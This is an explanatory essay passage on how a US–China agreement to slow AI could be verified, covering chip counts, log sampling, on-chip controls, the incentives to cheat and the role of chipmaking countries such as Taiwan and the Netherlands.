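The simplest way to verify a cap on compute is to count chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they find in data centres. An imperfect count might be good enough. At the rate of progress underlying the Institute for Progress's 13-month estimate, a country that secretly had 20% more compute than it declared would gain less than a month.

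Counting China's compute will get harder, though. Records from outside China cover much of it today, but they will cover a smaller share as Huawei produces more chips. Smuggling is also large enough that existing records are probably far from complete.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors could take samples from a data centre's activity logs. If 5% of possible samples would reveal forbidden training, 60 random samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the logs are genuine and the data centre is on the inspectors' list.

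Training used to be easier to tell apart from ordinary use because it required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Inspectors could have restricted training by limiting the connections between groups of chips. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers and requires less data exchange between chips. Limiting connections would therefore prevent less training than it once would have.

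Features built into chips could automate some of this work. A chip might keep a secure record of its computations, stop working unless someone renewed its licence, or prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a signal. Light travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the signal being sent must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Nobody has shown that such features would survive years of tampering by a government that owns the chips. Older chips would lack them, and each country would suspect the other's chips of containing back doors.

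Governments could limit capabilities instead of compute. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure. But a country could withhold its best model from testers.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would be even harder to verify internationally. He wants American companies to wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, and il Giornale says he has suggested a SALT-style limit on self-improvement with China. Checking it would require people inside the companies. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, but Anthropic would probably be reluctant to admit evaluators from Beijing, and Chinese companies just as reluctant to admit Americans.

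The broad outlines of verification are clear, but much of it remains untested. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) combines several methods in a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", an alarming incident. That starting point is probably realistic, since neither government currently wants a slowdown enough to accept intrusive inspections.

### Who has more to fear from cheating?

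A clear lead makes it easier for the leader to accept imperfect inspections. Suppose both countries halt, but one secretly continues with 5% of the compute that a leading developer had before. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate roughly implies, the secret project would run at about 22% of the old pace. The table shows the results in months of ordinary progress.

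| Lead when both halt | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Gap after a year if the leader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 4.7 months |
| 7 months | 31 months | 9.7 months |
| 12 months | 54 months | 14.7 months |

With a one-year lead, the United States would have more than four years to discover a secret Chinese project of this size before the project caught up, compared with less than a year if the lead were two months. The square-root rule may not hold for such small projects, and the calculation would fail if a spy stole the leader's model, but a longer lead does leave more room for error.

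The same lead gives China more to fear from American cheating, because China would start further behind and have less chance of recovering. China would therefore want stricter inspections of American companies than the United States would need of Chinese ones. American companies also have the most secrets worth stealing. For both reasons, the two sides would probably find it easier to agree on how to inspect China than on how to inspect the United States.

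Goldstein and Salib suggest reducing the burden by inspecting only the very best models. They compare this with New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear forces until relations broke down over Ukraine. Limiting inspections to the frontier would make them cheaper and less intrusive. But if more efficient algorithms let a small data centre do what once required a large one, inspectors would have to look at more sites each year.

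### Two countries or many?

An agreement between just the US and China would cover most of the world's AI compute. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 20, and the Trump administration has said it opposes "globalist" control of AI.

The supply chain is much less concentrated in those two countries. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Counting chips and carrying out Salib's threat would both require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Dutch support isn't guaranteed. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, describes a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands supported international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations. The Dutch foreign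 minister also insisted that export controls are his country's decision, and opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Other countries matter less as AI developers, at least for now. A Beijing economist quoted in the same report says Europe lacks the capital, staff and energy to build the most advanced systems. But a long slowdown would give other countries time to catch up, especially if research on algorithms continued. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Dozens of countries could afford that. The United States and China could start with a deal between themselves, but they would need to bring in the chipmaking countries almost immediately and many more countries within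 a few years.
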